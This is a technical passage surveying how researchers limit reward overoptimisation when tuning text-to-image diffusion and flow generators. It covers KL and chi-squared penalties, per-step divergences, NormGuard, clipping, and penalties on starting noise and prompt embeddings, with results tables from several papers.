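A bounded score rules out only this extreme failure. The score in the 2 per cent example was bounded, but the flaw still took over at β = 0.1.

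Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit if the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. They suggest that Gao and colleagues saw quality fall because the errors were not independent of quality. Independence is also doubtful for image rewards. For instance, HPSv3 tends to score colourful images higher, which is an error when the prompt asks for black and white.

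### Correlated proxies and a stricter penalty

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a proxy reasonable if it correlates positively with true reward over the original model's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy lowers true reward below the original model's.

This definition separates the two proxies in the five-output example. Over the original outputs, the rare-error proxy has a correlation of 0.93 with true reward, while the common-error proxy has a correlation of −0.43. Under the KL formula, as the penalty begins to weaken, true reward rises if the correlation is positive and falls if it is negative. Even a correlation of 0.93 doesn't make unlimited optimisation safe, because outputs d and e are too rare to affect the correlation much.

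Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, the average of (p(x)/p₀(x) − 1)² over the original outputs. They show that a suitable penalty of this kind guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. The link between correlation and chi-squared comes from the inequality

true gain ≥ c × proxy gain − √(1 − c²) × √(chi-squared)

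where c is the correlation and each gain is in standard deviations over the original outputs. With c = 0.93, a proxy gain of 1 at a chi-squared divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.56. With c = 0.5, the same change guarantees nothing.

Chi-squared penalises a rise in rare outputs much more heavily than KL divergence does. If a flaw spreads from 2 per cent of outputs to all of them, the KL divergence is 3.9 and the chi-squared is 49. For a flaw that began at one in a million, the values are 13.8 and almost a million. For one that began at 20 per cent, they are only 1.6 and 4, so even the chi-squared penalty offers little protection against common flaws.

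Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for comparing both the situations a model reaches and its individual actions. Their approach improved true reward in all four settings they tested, which were traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar regulation and language-model tuning. Chi-squared tended to be less sensitive than KL to the choice of weight. None of the tests used an image generator. Chi-squared could be difficult to estimate for one, because a few images that had become vastly more likely would dominate the average.

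## Penalising departure from the original generator

The KL penalty in the previous section compares two probability distributions over finished images. Nobody can calculate those probabilities for a real generator, because the calculation would have to include every sequence of noisy images that could lead to the same picture. Developers instead penalise the difference between the tuned and original generators' predictions at each denoising step, which they can calculate.

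### A penalty at every denoising step

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, worked out an early version for text-to-image generators. They were concerned that a generator tuned on reward alone would overfit to the reward and lose skills that it already had. They proved that

KL between finished images ≤ sum over all steps of the average KL at that step

At each step, both generators receive the same prompt and noisy image, and the penalty averages the divergence between their output distributions over the noisy images that the tuned generator reaches. If the sum of these averages across all steps is small, the divergence between the two generators' distributions of finished images is guaranteed to be small too.

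Each step is easy to compare. The next noisy image follows a bell curve, centred on the generator's prediction, with a spread that the sampler fixes. Both generators have the same spread, so only the centres can differ:

KL at one step = ‖new centre − original centre‖² / (2 × spread²)

Suppose one of the numbers that make up the image has a centre of 0.50 under the original generator and 0.56 under the tuned one, with a spread of 0.1 under both. Its contribution is 0.06²/(2 × 0.1²) = 0.18. The contributions from all the numbers are summed.

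For flow models, Liu and colleagues rewrite this in terms of the velocity v that the network predicts:

KL at one step = (Δt/2) × (σ(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ)² × ‖v_new − v_original‖²

Here Δt is the step length and σ sets how much fresh noise the sampler adds. With their noise settings and ten equal steps, the factor in front of the squared difference is about 0.018 at t = 0.9, when the image is nearly all noise, and 1.42 at t = 0.1, when it is nearly finished. The same change in velocity is penalised 81 times as heavily at the later point. Since the broad layout forms first, this penalty constrains the steps that set the layout less than those that add fine detail. Zhu and colleagues use the squared difference with equal weight at all times.

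The sum can also be larger than the divergence it stands for. *PRDP*, a 2024 paper on reward tuning, proves that the sum equals the divergence between finished images plus the average divergence between the routes that lead to them. A tuned generator that produced exactly the same images as the original by a different route would therefore still incur a penalty.

### The original's habits, good and bad

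Because both generators receive the same prompt, the penalty keeps the tuned generator close to whatever the original does with that prompt. This helps to preserve the original's ability to follow prompts, but it also favours the original's mistakes. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores only 24 per cent on GenEval's position prompts, such as a bench to the left of a bear, so on these prompts the penalty mostly favours wrong arrangements. A strong enough reward can outweigh the penalty, and Liu and colleagues' tuned version reached 99 per cent.

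The formula also doesn't account for meaning, so it gives no extra weight to the things the prompt mentions. An object 40 pixels square in a 1,024-pixel-square image covers 1,600 of about a million pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of that object by the full range adds 1,600 to the squared difference. Brightening the whole picture by 0.05 adds about 2,600. Deleting a small object that the user asked for can therefore be penalised less than a slight change in brightness. The exact numbers would differ for real generators, which work on a compressed version of the image.

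### Turning the penalty up

The clearest test of different penalty strengths comes from *PRDP*. Its method uses the fact that, at the best trade-off between reward and KL, any two images a and b for the same prompt satisfy

log(new/original probability of a) − log(new/original probability of b) = (score of a − score of b)/β

Training adjusts the generator until its probabilities fit this equation as closely as possible. The normalising constant Z from the previous section is the same for both images, so it cancels.

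The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the LAION aesthetic score, using 45 prompts, each naming a common animal. They compared three penalty strengths with DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method that has no KL penalty. The table gives averages over 64 images for each of the same 45 prompts. They did not use HPSv2 or PickScore in training.

| Generator | β | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
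|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO | No penalty | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| PRDP | 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP | 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP | 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

Generators tuned with DDPO or with the weakest penalty produced similar pictures for every prompt, whichever animal it named, because the aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt. With β = 10, the pictures showed the named animals again and the HPSv2 score returned to the untuned generator's level, while the generator kept about half of DDPO's gain in aesthetic score.

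The results at β = 1 are harder to interpret, because HPSv2 was below its untuned value and PickScore was above its own. Both scores also favour attractive images, so either could rise while the images matched their prompts less well. A prompt that is just one animal's name is an easy test of fidelity, and it can't show whether the penalty would preserve a requested number, position or style.

The values of β have little meaning outside this experiment. The paper's code averages the log-probabilities over 50 denoising steps, so β = 10 would correspond to 0.2 in code that summed them. For other rewards and larger sets of prompts, the same researchers chose values between 0.000003 and 0.00003.

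### With and without the penalty on a newer generator

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without a KL penalty. They set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.04 for GenEval and for the accuracy of text in the images, and to 0.01 for PickScore. They then used DeQA, a model that rates images for distortion and damaged texture, to check image quality on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts that they hadn't used in training.

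| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the training task | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore on DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Written words | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Written words | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
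| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 |

The untuned generator scored 0.63 on GenEval, 0.59 on written words and 21.72 on PickScore's own test prompts. For the first two rewards, the KL penalty prevented most of the damage and barely lowered the final score. Those rewards check only whether certain objects or letters are present, so the rest of the picture can deteriorate without lowering the reward. The penalty discourages such changes.

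With PickScore as the reward, the versions with and without the penalty scored almost the same on every measure in the table. But only the version without the penalty converged on one style and gave nearly identical pictures from different starting noise.

The penalised runs took longer to reach the same reward. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to stopping training early, whereas Gao and colleagues had found no difference between the two in their language models.

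### Slower learning and a possible ceiling

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured the drawbacks of the penalty on the same generator, with training runs of equal length. The table gives the results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. Variety is the average distance between images for the same prompt.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | CLIP similarity × 100 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
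| Untuned | 0.63 | 9.70 | 28.2 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 28.5 | 15.91 |
| KL on every image, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 28.7 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without its variety term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 28.6 | 19.98 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 29.4 | 24.95 |

In this experiment, the ordinary KL penalty clearly protected variety and image quality, as measured by HPSv3. But GenEval was 13 points lower with the penalty than without it, and CLIP similarity barely differed between the two runs, so there is only slight evidence that the penalty protected the match to the prompt.

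He and colleagues argue that the penalty also limits how much training can improve a generator, because it discourages behaviour that the original never shows. To test this, they trained generators on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The untuned generator drew the right number 1 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent after training with β = 0.04, 27 per cent with β = 0.01 and 28 per cent with no penalty.

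The stronger penalty evidently held the generator back, but the weaker one barely lowered its score on this test. All the runs were the same length, so the low result at β = 0.04 could reflect slow learning instead of a permanent limit. Liu and colleagues' generator did reach 0.95 on GenEval with the same β.

The two studies' values of β are not directly comparable, because He and colleagues didn't divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores in the penalised GenEval run in the table. If that standard deviation were 0.25, the advantages would be a quarter as large as with the division, and a β of 0.01 would restrain the generator about as much as 0.04 does with it.

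### Penalising some images more than others

He et al. address these drawbacks by applying the penalty only where they distrust the reward. They calculate the share of other images in the batch that each image beats on the training reward, then subtract its average share on two other models, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. Suppose a picture of a shop sign beats 95 per cent of the batch for accurate lettering, but only 30 per cent on the aesthetic score and 20 per cent on ImageReward. The difference is 95 − 25 = 70 points, which suggests that the picture gained its high reward by sacrificing other qualities.

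GARDO applies the KL penalty to roughly the tenth of images with the largest differences. It replaces the reference model with the current generator when the generator has moved a set distance from the reference, or after a set number of steps. A separate term gives good images more credit if they are unlike the others in their group.

The full method matched the unpenalised run on GenEval and kept much more of the original quality. The variety term accounts for part of that success, since without it the HPSv3 score ended more than a point below the untuned generator's. The choice of checking models also matters, because no disagreement will appear if they share the reward's bias. For example, an aesthetic predictor would be unlikely to flag an attractive colour photograph that should have been black and white.

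Replacing the reference also weakens the link with the original generator, because after several replacements the generator can be far from where it started and still receive only a small penalty. In a longer run on rendering written words, from 600 to 1,400 steps, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96 while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and GenEval from 0.65 to 0.60. These declines are mild, but the researchers didn't report a much longer run.

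Zhu and colleagues vary the penalty in a simpler way in their method, Centered Reward Distillation. They scale the reward to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply each image's penalty by it:

penalty weight for an image = its reward × β

The penalty scales with the image's reward. At a reward of 0.2, a fifth of the full penalty applies, so the generator can change quickly where it is doing badly. The full penalty applies at a reward of 1, which limits further change once there is little left to gain. This scaling needs no additional models, but it treats a good image the same as one that exploits the reward.

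The tuned generator reached 0.93 on GenEval. On DrawBench, CLIP similarity rose from 27.99 to 28.44 and HPSv2.1 from 0.279 to 0.284. In a separate comparison, the varying weight sped up training with little visible loss of quality. A larger β generally gave better-looking images but slower progress.

### Penalising only excess strength

A squared difference treats every kind of change alike. In *NORMGUARD*, Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of the change that makes tuned images look harsh. They examined three training methods: DiffusionNFT, the related forward-process method AWM, and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse images. In all three, tuning made the predicted velocities 5 to 15 per cent longer than the original generator's.

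Longer velocities make the image overshoot. Pan and colleagues calculate that lengthening every velocity by a small fraction δ raises the average squared size of the generator's output by about 2δ. In the two settings where they measured brightness, its variation within the image rose by 24 and 46 per cent, which viewers see as strong contrast and over-sharpened edges.

Shortening the velocities after training didn't help, since the images became over-sharpened and unnaturally lit. The researchers therefore added a penalty during training:

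penalty = λ × max(0, (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_original‖²)/‖v_original‖²)

A two-dimensional example shows how NormGuard differs from KL. Suppose the original velocity is (1, 0). Lengthening it to (1.1, 0) gives a squared difference of 0.01 but a NormGuard penalty of 0.21λ. Turning it to (0, 1) gives a squared difference of 2 and no NormGuard penalty. NormGuard therefore doesn't limit how much the generator can change its images to increase the reward, as long as the velocities don't get longer.

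Two vision-language judges preferred the NormGuard images in all seven tested combinations of generator, method and reward. With DiffusionNFT and PickScore on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for example, GPT-4.1 preferred them in 67 per cent of comparisons and the ordinary tuned images in 30 per cent. Adding NormGuard hardly changed the reward scores.

NormGuard also works alongside a KL penalty. On FLUX.2-klein, a detector of AI-generated images gave an average realism score of 0.240 without either penalty and 0.274 with NormGuard alone. With a KL weight of 0.001, adding NormGuard raised the score from 0.256 to 0.329. These scores measure how natural the images look. NormGuard does not directly prevent drift from the prompt, because a velocity of the right length can still lead to the wrong picture.

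### Staying close to the previous update

Several training methods limit how far the generator moves in one update, but this does not necessarily keep it near the original. Clipping, for instance, limits only the ratio of a step's new probability to its old one, so small updates can still add up to a large departure.

KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so many small updates in the same direction can add up to a large divergence from the original. Suppose each update moves a step's centre by 0.01 times its spread, always in the same direction. Each version then diverges from the previous one by only 0.00005. After 1,000 updates, the centre has moved by ten times the spread, and the divergence from the original is 50.

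*PRDP* reports that DDPO needed clipping to train stably even on the 45 animal prompts, yet it was also the method that ended up drawing much the same picture for every animal.

Clipping can also fail to limit updates in flow models, as *GRPO-Guard* explains. If the new and old centres are d spreads apart, the logarithm of the probability ratio has a mean of −d²/2 and a standard deviation of d. The ratio is above 1 about 31 per cent of the time when d = 1, but only about 2 per cent when d = 4. For a good image, clipping takes effect only when the ratio rises far enough above 1. If that almost never happens, clipping does little to limit the push towards images with high rewards, including those that score well because of errors in the reward.

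*GRPO-Guard* reports that during ordinary Flow-GRPO training, no ratios exceeded the upper limit, but many fell below the lower limit at the last denoising step. It proposes adding d²/2 back to the logarithm of each ratio and rescaling the result so that all steps have a similar spread. The method also balances update sizes across steps.

The researchers compared this repair with a KL penalty of 0.04 on the written-word task. The KL penalty slowed learning considerably, while the repaired clipping learned faster and reached a higher score on a combination of held-out reward models. People also judged 100 pairs of images from the repaired and ordinary methods on image quality, match to the text and overall quality. The paper claims a clear advantage for the repaired method in image quality and overall quality, but not in match to the text.

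The moving copies in forward-process methods have a similar limitation. When Zhu and colleagues tried a copy that followed the generator quickly, training sped up, but the divergence from the original generator became large and unstable, and the images ended up as plain lettering on flat backgrounds. Their final method uses a slower copy and a separate penalty for distance from the frozen original.

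### Choosing which version of the original to stay near

The same frozen weights can produce very different results depending on guidance. Cao and colleagues report that untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.63 on GenEval at its standard guidance scale of 4.5, but only 0.28 at a scale of 1, which means no guidance. CLIP similarity was 0.2868 with standard guidance and 0.2379 without it.

Many forward-process methods train without guidance because it is faster. Penalising departure from the original generator's unguided predictions then keeps the tuned generator near a much weaker starting point than the guided original. Zhu and colleagues instead penalise the distance between the tuned generator's unguided prediction and the original's guided one. Without a reward, this penalty would train the generator to imitate guidance.

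Cao and colleagues' method, Advantage-Gated Adaptation, applies guidance to both generators before comparing them, so the penalty measures the change that affects the picture. At a guidance scale of 4.5, the guided prediction is 4.5 times the prompted prediction minus 3.5 times the unprompted one. If tuning raises a number in the prompted prediction by 0.1, the guided prediction rises by 0.45 when the unprompted one stays the same, but by only 0.1 when the unprompted one also rises by 0.1.

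They also show that choosing the guided reference is mathematically the same as keeping the unguided one and adding a bonus to the reward. The bonus is larger for images that guidance makes more likely. The bonus can help when the task reward doesn't measure image quality, as with GenEval.

Stronger guidance can make tuning less stable. In a comparison of several guidance scales for training on written words, a scale of 6 gave the untuned generator a slightly higher HPSv3 score than 4.5 did (10.04 against 9.96). But tuning at 6 led to over-saturated images and a sharp decline after 150 steps, while tuning at 4.5 remained stable.

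With the scale at 4.5, tuning raised GenEval from 0.63 to 0.96 and left CLIP similarity on DrawBench almost unchanged, at 0.2864. The penalty may not be the only reason, because GenEval itself rewards including the requested objects, which is part of following the prompt. PickScore is a harder test because it often favours attractive images over faithful ones. Training on PickScore lowered CLIP similarity to 0.2790 even with the guided reference, while raising ImageReward from 0.92 to 1.38 and the aesthetic score from 5.44 to 6.16.

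That fall could reflect drift or added detail, and the study doesn't report a question-by-question check of the images' contents that might distinguish the two.

Comparing Advantage-Gated Adaptation with other methods requires care because most of the others ran without guidance. The table compares each method's CLIP similarity with that of the untuned generator at the same guidance scale. RAM is another forward-process method.

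| Method | Guidance scale | Untuned | After GenEval training | After PickScore training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage-Gated Adaptation | 4.5 | 0.2868 | 0.2864 | 0.2790 |
| Same method, no guidance | 1 | 0.2379 | 0.2752 | 0.2707 |
| AWM | 1 | 0.2379 | 0.2791 | 0.2638 |
| DiffusionNFT | 1 | 0.2379 | 0.2749 | 0.2659 |
| RAM | 1 | 0.2379 | 0.2795 | 0.2854 |

Every unguided method gained a good deal of CLIP similarity over its own starting point, but appears to have lost some when compared with the guided original. The researchers took RAM's figure for PickScore from step 120 because its images deteriorated later, while the other PickScore runs lasted 400 steps.

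The guided version finished with higher CLIP similarity than the unguided version of the same method on both rewards. But the researchers changed the guidance in training, the reference and the final images at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reference. Every method in the table also had some penalty for distance from a frozen original, with the same weight, so the table doesn't show what would have happened without one.

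How much tuning appears to harm a generator can depend on the baseline. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on written words, DiffusionNFT had a CLIP similarity of 24.08 on DrawBench, against 27.99 for the untuned generator with guidance. But DiffusionNFT normally runs without guidance, and Cao and colleagues' untuned generator scored about the same without it, 23.79 on this scale. Missing guidance could therefore explain most of the apparent drop in prompt-following, although the two studies' settings may differ slightly. It explains less of the fall in ImageReward, which was −0.81 after tuning and −0.50 for the untuned generator without guidance.

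## Keeping the starting noise within its usual range

When a developer optimises a single image's starting noise and leaves the generator frozen, the corresponding proximity penalty keeps that noise similar to the random noise the generator normally receives.

### How ReNO searches for better noise

ReNO, from 2024, works with generators that make an image in one step, so the gradient has to pass back through the network only once. It draws random noise, makes an image, scores it and moves the noise in the direction that raises the score. It does this up to 50 times and keeps the highest-scoring image, which takes 20 to 50 seconds. Eyring and colleagues maximise

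ImageReward + CLIP similarity + 5 × HPSv2 + 0.05 × PickScore + 0.01 × K(ε)

The weights allow for the reward models' different scales. If every score ran from 0 to 1, ImageReward would count four times as much as HPSv2 or CLIP similarity, and eight times as much as PickScore. The last term is the proximity penalty:

K(ε) = (d − 1) log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

Here d is how many random numbers make up the noise, and ‖ε‖ is the noise's length, the square root of the sum of their squares. For SDXL-Turbo, d is 16,384 and K is highest at a length of √16,383, or about 128. Random noise has a length between 126.6 and 129.4 about 95 per cent of the time. A length of 138 would lower the objective by about 1, which is a lot when most ImageReward scores lie between −2 and 2.

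Penalising improbable noise directly would not work, because the most probable set of numbers under a bell curve is all zeros, which is nothing like the noise a generator normally receives.

ReNO also shortens any gradient longer than 0.1, which limits how far each step can move the noise. The noise can still move far over many steps, because momentum carries 90 per cent of each movement into the next. If all 50 gradients pointed the same way, the noise would move about 205 units, further than the typical distance of 181 between two unrelated noise samples. In practice gradients change direction, and Eyring and colleagues report that the final image usually keeps many details of the first one.

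They argue that a well-calibrated generator with frozen weights should not produce reward-hacked images as long as the noise stays close to its usual distribution. To illustrate this, they rewarded one colour channel and penalised the other two. The car in the picture changed colour first and the background followed, but the image did not become a solid block of colour.

ReNO also raised SD-Turbo's score from 0.49 to 0.62 on GenEval, whose object detector was not one of the rewards. People preferred SD-Turbo's ReNO images to its ordinary ones in 77 per cent of comparisons. These results don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the four rewards, the shortened gradients and the limit of 50 steps may all have helped.

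### Why length is a weak test

A list of 16,384 ones has a length of exactly 128, so it gets almost the highest possible value of K, even though it is nothing like random noise. The average of 16,384 random numbers from a standard normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1/128, so an average of 1 is 128 standard deviations above the expected value of 0.

Checking the average as well would rule out that example, but not a checkerboard of 1 and −1, which has an average of zero and the same length. Checking the whole spread of values isn't enough either, because sorting a real noise sample from lowest to highest keeps the same values but turns the noise into a smooth gradient.

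The length penalty constrains only the noise's length, leaving its direction free. Eyring and colleagues found that ReNO made images from different starting noise more varied, and suggested this was because it added structure to the noise and moved its average away from the usual zero. If they are right, the optimised noise was no longer typical, even with the penalty.

### Looking for patterns in the noise

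Tang, Peng and colleagues introduced a stricter penalty, PRNO, in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*. It divides the noise into small groups of numbers, four by default. In random noise, the average of these groups is close to zero in every position, and the numbers within a group are unrelated. PRNO calculates an upper limit on the probability that random noise would depart from this pattern as far as the optimised noise has, and penalises low values. For the list of ones, the limit is 2 × exp(−2048), so the penalty is very large.

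Checking the noise in small groups can still miss large patterns. For example, if the second half of the noise were an exact copy of the first half, the groups of four would look normal.

Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, use a Fourier transform to break the noise into waves of different frequencies. Random noise has roughly equal strength at all frequencies, and after scaling its average strength should be about 0.886. A regular pattern concentrates its strength in a few frequencies. The list of ones, for example, has a strength of 128 at frequency zero and 0 at every other frequency.

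The penalty averages the strengths in groups of 16 frequencies and compares each average with a target of 0.875. Using group averages lets individual frequencies differ in strength, as they do a good deal in real noise. Two further terms, called moments, keep the average of the noise values near 0 and the average of their squares near 1.

Hwang and colleagues tested each penalty without a reward by using it to reshape a checkerboard. The checkerboard was still clearly visible after 10,000 steps with the length penalty, and some structure remained with PRNO. Their own penalty produced noise with no visible pattern, in about a fiftieth of the time PRNO took.

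They then optimised the LAION aesthetic score on FLUX, using simple prompts that named animals, and held out ImageReward and HPSv2. The table gives the results after 500 steps.

| Penalty on the noise | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 5.99 | 0.830 | 0.2958 |
| No penalty | 8.11 | 0.346 | 0.2641 |
| KL | 8.14 | 0.423 | 0.2735 |
| Kurtosis (how common extreme values are) | 8.05 | 0.804 | 0.2920 |
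| Length, as in ReNO | 8.15 | 0.775 | 0.2883 |
| PRNO | 8.08 | 0.638 | 0.2833 |
| Moments and spectrum | 8.44 | 0.840 | 0.2927 |

Without a penalty, both held-out scores fell sharply. Most of the decline came early. After 100 steps, ImageReward had already dropped to 0.399, while the aesthetic score had risen by only 0.4. The moment and spectrum penalty prevented nearly all of the decline and also gave the highest aesthetic score.

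The length penalty did better than the list of ones would suggest, preventing about 89 per cent of the fall in ImageReward and 76 per cent of the fall in HPSv2. A flaw in a penalty matters only if optimisation leads to noise that the penalty wrongly allows. The KL penalty did much worse, even though it checks both the average and the spread of the numbers, so a stricter test isn't reliably a better penalty.

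The choice of reward mattered too. When Hwang and colleagues optimised PickScore instead of the aesthetic score, both held-out scores rose even without a penalty, and ImageReward went from 0.483 to 0.520. With the moment and spectrum penalty, it reached 0.590. Much of the difference between the two rewards is probably because PickScore takes the prompt into account, unlike the aesthetic score.

### Changing the strength, or replacing the penalty

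That comparison used a strength of 2 for every penalty. Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, tried several strengths and also tested an alternative to penalties. The table shows the results after 200 steps for the weakest and strongest settings they tried, again with the aesthetic score as the reward.

| Method | Strength | Aesthetic score | PickScore | HPSv2 |
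|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | – | 5.99 | 0.2192 | 0.2958 |
| Length, as in ReNO | 0.5 | 7.19 | 0.2142 | 0.2714 |
| Length, as in ReNO | 4 | 7.23 | 0.2191 | 0.2887 |
| PRNO | 0.5 | 6.91 | 0.2109 | 0.2606 |
| PRNO | 4 | 6.99 | 0.2203 | 0.2979 |
| Moments and spectrum | 0.5 | 7.10 | 0.2146 | 0.2769 |
| Moments and spectrum | 4 | 7.05 | 0.2210 | 0.2934 |
| Projection | – | 8.91 | 0.2203 | 0.2986 |

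Strengthening each penalty raised both held-out scores and hardly changed the aesthetic score. At a strength of 4, PRNO had a higher HPSv2 score than the moment and spectrum penalty, so the ranking in the earlier comparison may partly reflect the strength that Hwang and colleagues chose. Hwang and Sung didn't test strengths above 4, where the held-out scores might have improved further.

Their alternative, projection, doesn't require choosing a penalty strength. They divide the frequencies into blocks of 16 and fix two totals in each block, the sum of the frequencies' strengths and the sum of the squares of those strengths, at the values expected of random noise. At every step, they replace both the reward gradient and the noise with the nearest versions that meet these conditions. The conditions always hold, even when the reward is large enough to outweigh a penalty.

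Projection raised the aesthetic score much further than any penalty did, and it didn't lower the held-out scores. Its lead over the length penalty was smaller on SANA-Sprint, another one-step generator (8.16 against 7.61). All the held-out scores came from preference models, so these experiments don't directly test whether the images still contained everything the prompt described.

*What Is It Like to Be a Noise?* (Chang, Lascheit and colleagues, 2026) compares local statistics of the noise with those of a typical random sample. *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* describes a noise search that needs no gradients, so it can use rewards that don't provide them.

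### Typical noise can still give an unusual image

The argument for ReNO has a gap that better tests of the noise can't close. Calibration describes how often a generator makes each kind of image from random noise, but optimised noise is selected for its score. If one image in a million has a flaw that the reward model overrates, the noise behind that image can have a typical length and spectrum, and an optimiser can find it despite its rarity.

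Hwang and Sung's results can be used to estimate how rare the optimised images are. Single FLUX images had an average aesthetic score of 5.99, while the best of 60 averaged 6.53 and the best of 200 averaged 6.65. These figures fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.24. On that curve, the 7.13 they report for the moment and spectrum penalty would occur about once in a million images. The 8.91 from projection is 12 standard deviations above the average, which random sampling would practically never reach. Real scores may not follow a bell curve that far out, but the optimised images are clearly unusual.

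The images as a group had also changed. FID was 14.5 between two sets made from random noise and about 26 between either set and the optimised images. Variety had not fallen, and Hwang and Sung regard the shift as a real improvement. The KL penalty on the generator would have discouraged it, but a noise penalty has the same value for all noise that passes its test, however rare the resulting image.

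Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that penalties on noise are not enough. They tested Tang and colleagues' method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the PRNO penalty switched on. When they rewarded dark images, the method produced almost completely black pictures and left out the white cat in the prompt. When they rewarded the aesthetic score, a prompt for a fly produced an attractive picture without a fly.

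The optimiser had far more freedom in these runs than in ReNO. It adjusted the fresh noise added at each of 100 denoising steps as well as the starting noise, which is about 1.6 million numbers, compared with 16,384 for the starting noise alone.

Zhai and colleagues' own penalty compares denoising from the optimised noise with denoising from the original noise. At each step, the generator predicts a direction towards more probable images, known as the score function. For each process, the penalty adds up the squared sizes of these predictions, weighted by the noise level. It then subtracts the total for the optimised noise from the total for the original noise. This is a rough measure of distance, since two different images can have equal totals and the result can be negative.

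In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images to those from Tang and colleagues' method in 80 per cent of comparisons. CLIP similarity, multiplied by 100, was 25.96 for MIRA and 22.96 for the other method. But MIRA raised the aesthetic score only from 5.37 to 5.65, while the other method raised it to 9.04. Much of MIRA's advantage could come from optimising less. Showing that its penalty is better would require a comparison at equal aesthetic scores.

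### The generator sets the limit

At best, a noise penalty limits the search to images that the frozen generator could plausibly make for the user's prompt. The result can be more faithful to the prompt than the generator's average image, but only if the generator can draw what the prompt describes and the reward model recognises it. With ReNO, SD-Turbo's GenEval score rose from 0.51 to 0.82 for prompts with two objects, but only from 0.07 to 0.12 for prompts that specified a position. Eyring and colleagues suspect that the reward models partly explain the smaller gain, because they are poor at judging how the parts of a scene fit together.

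Like the KL penalty, a noise penalty does little to prevent unfaithful images that the generator makes readily, such as a colour version of the black-and-white hallway, because the noise behind them is as typical as the noise behind faithful ones. It also does little to prevent changes to details that the prompt leaves open, which is why ReNO could change the race and gender of the people in its images even with its penalty switched on.

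## Changing the prompt's embedding while holding it near the original

A developer can also leave the weights and the starting noise unchanged and optimise the prompt's embedding. A penalty then keeps the new embedding close to the one the text encoder produced from the user's words.

### Points that no sentence reaches

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a prompt's embedding consists of 77 lists of 768 numbers, or 59,136 numbers. A user can change these only by changing the words. The number of possible prompts is finite, so prompts produce only scattered points among all possible embeddings. An optimiser can change every number by any amount, and it almost always ends at an embedding that no prompt produces.

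An embedding can easily drift away from the original prompt. It can move from "cat" to "person" in many small steps, each of which raises the score a little, whereas the same change in a written prompt would be large and visible. The user also has no text to read that would show the change.

Deckers, Peters and Potthast (2023), in *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts*, introduced this approach without a proximity penalty. They passed the gradient of the LAION aesthetic score back to the prompt's embedding and found that small changes to the embedding made small changes to the image. But embeddings of abnormal length gave corrupted images, and when they pushed the aesthetic score far enough, the images "no longer fit the original prompt". To guard against this, they relied on the user to look at successive images and decide when to stop.

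For one prompt, an embedding optimised with a single starting noise also generally raised the aesthetic score of images generated from 65 different starting noises.

Changing an embedding can therefore make it unlike the embedding of any text, which tends to damage the image, or make it resemble the embedding of a different text, which gives a good image of the wrong thing, such as a person instead of a cat. Checking the embedding's length might prevent some of the damage, but it would not prevent the change of subject.

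### The three terms of PEO

Margaryan, Wan and Tuytelaars (2025), in *PEO*, added a penalty to this approach. Their method, Prompt Embedding Optimization, is meant for short prompts such as "photo of a girl", and it maximises

aesthetic score/10 + 0.5 × cos(image, new embedding) + 0.5 × cos(original embedding, new embedding)

The LAION predictor computes the aesthetic score, and CLIP produces the image's vector. The last term is the prompt preservation term. The Adam optimiser takes up to ten steps with a learning rate of 0.01, so each number in the embedding moves by roughly 0.1 at most.

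The second term compares the image with the embedding being optimised, so it can rise without the image matching the prompt any better. Suppose the prompt asks for a dog in a red hat and the generator leaves out the hat. The second term can rise because the hat appears in the image, or because the embedding moves towards that of a dog without a hat. Only the third term involves what the user wrote, and it doesn't involve the image.

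The third term also does little to discourage small changes, because a cosine falls slowly as the angle increases from zero. The table shows how much turning away from the original embedding lowers the third term, and how large a rise in aesthetic score would offset this if the second term stayed the same.

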